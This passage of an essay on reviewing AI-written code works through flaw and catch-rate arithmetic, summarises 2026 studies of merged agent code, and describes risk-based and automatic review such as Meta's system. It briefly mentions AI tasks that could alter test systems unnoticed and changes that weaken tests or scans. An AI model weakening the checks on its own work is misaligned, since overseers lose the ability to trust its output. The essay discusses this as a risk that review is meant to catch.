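Without the assistant, 12 changes a month have a flaw, and reviewers catch 7.2 and miss 4.8. With it, 20 have a flaw, and reviewers catch 8 and miss 12. Doubling the number of changes alone would have raised the number of missed flawed changes from 4.8 to 9.6. The assistant's lower flaw rate brings that down to 8, but reviewers now have 15 minutes per change instead of 30, and the resulting drop in their catch rate raises it to 12.

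To get back to 4.8 escaped flaws, reviewers would have to catch 76% of the flawed changes, more than the 60% they caught when they had twice as much time for each change. Even at 60%, 8 flaws would escape. The team could also limit the number of changes. If reviewers can catch 60% at a slower pace, the team can merge 240 changes a month without letting more than 4.8 flaws escape.

Holding the total at 4.8 escaped flaws a month may be too strict, since the team now delivers more features. But features have risen by only 30%, the same as the rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found, so escaped flaws per feature nearly double, from 0.24 to 0.46. Keeping them at 0.24 would allow 6.2 escaped flaws a month and require a catch rate of 69%. If features had doubled along with the changes, a catch rate of 52% would be enough.

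### Which assumption changes the decision

Suppose the team has to decide whether to keep merging 400 changes a month with its present review. Its standard is that escaped flaws should take up no more time than before, which was 48 hours a month. They now take up 120. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption about the assistant's changes | Range tried | Hours lost per month | Value that meets the standard |
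|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | 3% to 7% | 72 to 168 | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% to 20% | 40 to 160 | 76% |
| Hours lost per escaped flaw | 5 to 20 | 60 to 240 | 4 |
| Correlation between escaped flaws | 0 to 0.05 | 120 on average | none |

Only the catch rate changes the decision within these ranges. The ranges are assumptions too, and if most of the assistant's flaws were cosmetic, they might well take up less than 4 hours each. Two smaller improvements can also change the decision together, even if neither would alone. With a flaw rate of 3% and a catch rate of 60%, for example, 4.8 flaws escape.

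Correlation leaves the average at 12 flaws a month, but a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 16. The team may therefore need a limit on its worst month as well as on its average.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The drop from 60% to 40% is the least certain number in the example and the most important. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing what happens to review under such a load. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

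The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only by half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

By these figures, the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. He and colleagues didn't measure a catch rate. If reviewers caught flaws only when they wrote a comment, and those reviews were as thorough as before, a catch rate of 60% would have fallen to about 32%. The AI reviewers presumably made up for some of that drop, but it is unclear how much.

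The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, but their share fell because the total number of pull requests rose faster.

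Reverts are a particularly poor measure of security flaws. Developers usually revert a change because something visibly stopped working. A missing login check or a certificate check that does nothing causes no visible failure, so nobody has a reason to revert the change until someone finds or exploits the flaw. By then, other code may depend on the change, and the developers will probably patch the flaw instead.

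### What happens to AI code after merging

Several studies from 2026 follow AI-written and human-written code after it is merged, and their results conflict. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines that agents wrote and 2.7% of those that people wrote. Overall, agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Agents' code also had 1.51 times as many high-severity scanner findings per line as human code.

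Xia and Miller found no significant difference in reverts, but reverts were too rare to rule out a large one. The data are consistent with agents having anywhere from 43% fewer reverts to three and a half times as many.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a more favourable result with older data. Within 90 days of merging, the revert rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Security problems appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Kraishan searched for these problems using text patterns for eight types of weakness, which would have missed most cases where a check was missing. A pull request counted as reverted if a later commit to its most-edited file mentioned a revert in its message. This method can include reverts of someone else's work, and Kraishan notes that it misses rewrites that aren't labelled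 as reverts.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people by tracing bug fixes in Python projects back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four periods. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that AI-written changes came just before a bug fix less often than chance would predict, but that changes by one agent, OpenHands, had a revert rate 34% higher than human changes.

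Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and classified the later changes in two ways. AI code needed 32% fewer corrections than human code when they relied mainly on keywords and 37% more when they used language models, but neither difference was significant. Keywords mislead because developers write "fix" for many kinds of change, including changes to code style.

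How often AI and human code is later changed also varies widely between projects. In one project that Rahman and colleagues examined, later changes affected 17% of the agents' lines and 93% of the human ones. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. A team therefore can't rely on a published ratio and has to compare AI and human code within its own projects.

Xia and Miller provide some evidence that review helps. They compared how often later changes replaced or removed lines written by agents and by humans. The agents' rate relative to the human rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is weak support for any particular amount of review, because projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation.

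### Matching the check to the error

Since reviewers' time is short, they shouldn't spend it on errors that a program finds more cheaply.

| Kind of error | Check that suits it | Check that adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | Running the code | Reading the assistant's explanation |
| Invented or malicious package | Looking up the package, its age and its owner before installing it | Installing it to see whether it works |
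| Misread request | A trial by the person who asked, or tests with independently known results | Tests that the same agent wrote afterwards |
| Missing security check | A security scan, attack tests and a person who knows the system | Ordinary functional tests |
| Outdated call | Current official documentation and a scan for outdated packages | Votes on an old answer |
| Flaw repeated from nearby code | A search of the whole project for the same pattern | Checking that the new code matches the old |

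*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends placing the package check between an agent's proposal and the installation command, a step that existing controls don't reliably cover.

The last row is based on *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), which found that agents can write much less secure code when the existing code is insecure. Agents may then copy an old human flaw many times, and a reviewer who values consistency may approve each copy. Repairing the old code first could prevent more flaws than reviewing the new code more closely.

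Most of these rules should apply equally to code that a developer copies from a forum. The snippet may lack the same check, and the submitter may understand it no better than they would an assistant's answer. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers expect different kinds of explanation and accountability when a contribution seems AI-written. It would make more sense to ask for that explanation and accountability whenever the submitter didn't write the code. For a forum snippet, the developer should also record the link and check whether the answer has changed.

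Review rules for AI output and human code can differ where the kinds of error differ. Checking for invented packages is mainly useful for AI output, and checking for later corrections is mainly useful for copied answers. Otherwise, a team needs evidence that fewer flaws of the kind a rule targets get past review in its human code before it applies a lighter rule to that code.

### When a person has to look

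The team in the example can spend more time on some changes than others instead of giving each one 15 minutes. Suppose 100 of its 400 changes affect logins, payments or personal data, and these contain 12 of the 20 flaws. If every change gets 15 minutes and reviewers catch 40% of the flaws, 7.2 of those 12 escape. If reviewers instead spend 45 minutes on each of these 100 changes and catch 80%, only 2.4 escape. That leaves 5 minutes for each of the other 300 changes. If reviewers catch 20% of the 8 flaws in those changes, 6.4 escape.

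The total falls from 12 to 8.8 with no additional hours. That is still above the earlier 4.8, but if the same proportion of the old flaws was in sensitive code, about 2.9 flaws used to escape there each month, and fewer do now. Whether the team accepts more flaws elsewhere depends on how easily it can undo them.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) likewise recommends adapting review to risk. A high-risk change might need a separate scan, tests by both people and AI, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation change might need far less.

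*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had approved and merged more than 331,000 code changes without human review. A model scores how likely each change is to cause harm, such as an outage. By default, AI-written changes can skip human review only if their scores are in the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for types of task with a strong record. An AI reviewer then reads the code, and any sign of risk rules out automatic approval. The default limit for human-written changes is stricter, at the lowest 5%.

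The system's changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so these rates don't show that automatic review works as well as human review. A fair test would randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

A person should review any change that deletes data, adds a package, weakens a test or scan, or affects permissions, encryption, payments or personal data. Meta also keeps code covered by financial-reporting rules out of automatic review, and excludes AI tasks that could alter its test systems without a person noticing. A person should also review any change that is hard to reverse, even if it is only one line.

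The reviewer also needs a change small enough to understand. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) reports that some teams refuse to review more than 500 lines at a time and require authors to review their own submissions first. Approving 2,000 lines without comment shouldn't count as a human review.

### When another model adds little

Suppose the team adds an AI reviewer to check the 12 flawed and 380 sound changes that remain after human review. If it flags half of the flawed changes and a tenth of the sound ones, people have 44 warnings to check, 6 of them correct. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 11 hours and prevents 60 hours of lost work. Six flaws still escape, which meets the per-feature standard but not the stricter one.

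If the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the author and the human reviewer, it might flag only one of the 12. People would then spend almost 10 hours checking 39 warnings to save 10 hours of work. False alarms are a concern because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements.

Repeating the same review isn't promising either. Song reports an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. In Song's newer experiment, a small model from another company did no better than the original model did when reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

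Different AI reviewers may also raise the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that, in reviews of scientific papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Code review may differ, but the result suggests adding one AI reviewer to a human one before adding a second AI. The AI reviewer is worth keeping only if it finds enough flaws that the existing checks miss to justify the time spent on its false alarms.

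### What to record and when to measure again

For each change, the team should record whether an assistant wrote it, the model version, any copied source, which checks it passed, who reviewed it and for how long. For each flaw, the team should record the type, the harm, who found it and which change introduced it. If a model turns out to make a particular mistake, the team can use these records to search for related flaws. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* proposes a similar public reporting system, organised by model version and type of prompt.

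Each change also needs a human owner. People made 87.7% of the later changes to agents' code in Rahman and colleagues' data. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) points out that if an agent both writes and fixes code and the supplier then withdraws the model, there may be no experienced person left who knows the code.

The records alone don't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows about the flaws that reviewers missed. The team can estimate it by having a second person thoroughly review a random sample of changes without seeing the first review. With 100 changes a month, the sample would contain about 15 flawed ones after three months. If ordinary review had caught 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 20% to 64%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the team's catch rate is below 76%. The second reviewer will also miss some flaws, probably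 the hard ones, so the true rate is likely lower than the estimate.

It seems reasonable to measure every quarter, and again whenever the model, the agent's instructions or the reviewers' workload changes substantially. Human review coverage at He and colleagues' company fell by 21 points in under a year, and Anthropic released three major models within five months, so a yearly measurement could have missed most of these changes.

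The team should tighten review if the interval for the catch rate lies entirely below the required level, or if a single serious flaw gets past the checks. If a serious flaw does get past, the team should send all changes of that type back to human review until it knows why the checks failed. A new model should start under the stricter rules even if its benchmark scores are better.

Relaxing review should take more evidence. At Meta, an AI task qualifies for automatic approval only after 60 days without an incident, few reverts or rejections, and a minimum number of merged changes, and it also has a daily limit. In 60 days, the team in the example would merge about 800 changes. If none caused a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as about 4 in 1,000, which may be acceptable for page layouts but not for payments. After relaxing a rule, the team should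 keep sending a random sample of those changes to human reviewers. Otherwise, it will find fewer flaws because nobody is checking for them, even if the changes are no better.

Teams need to measure human work too, but this is becoming difficult. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% of their supposedly human pull requests, which dated from before August 2025, showed signs of AI writing. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% of pull requests had an AI label by April 2026, and the remaining 10% were probably unusual. A team that wants a human baseline could randomly assign a few ordinary tasks each quarter to developers working without AI, and review the results in the same way. If the developers' flaw rate rises because they are out of practice, the team should record the new rate but keep its old limit on escaped flaws.
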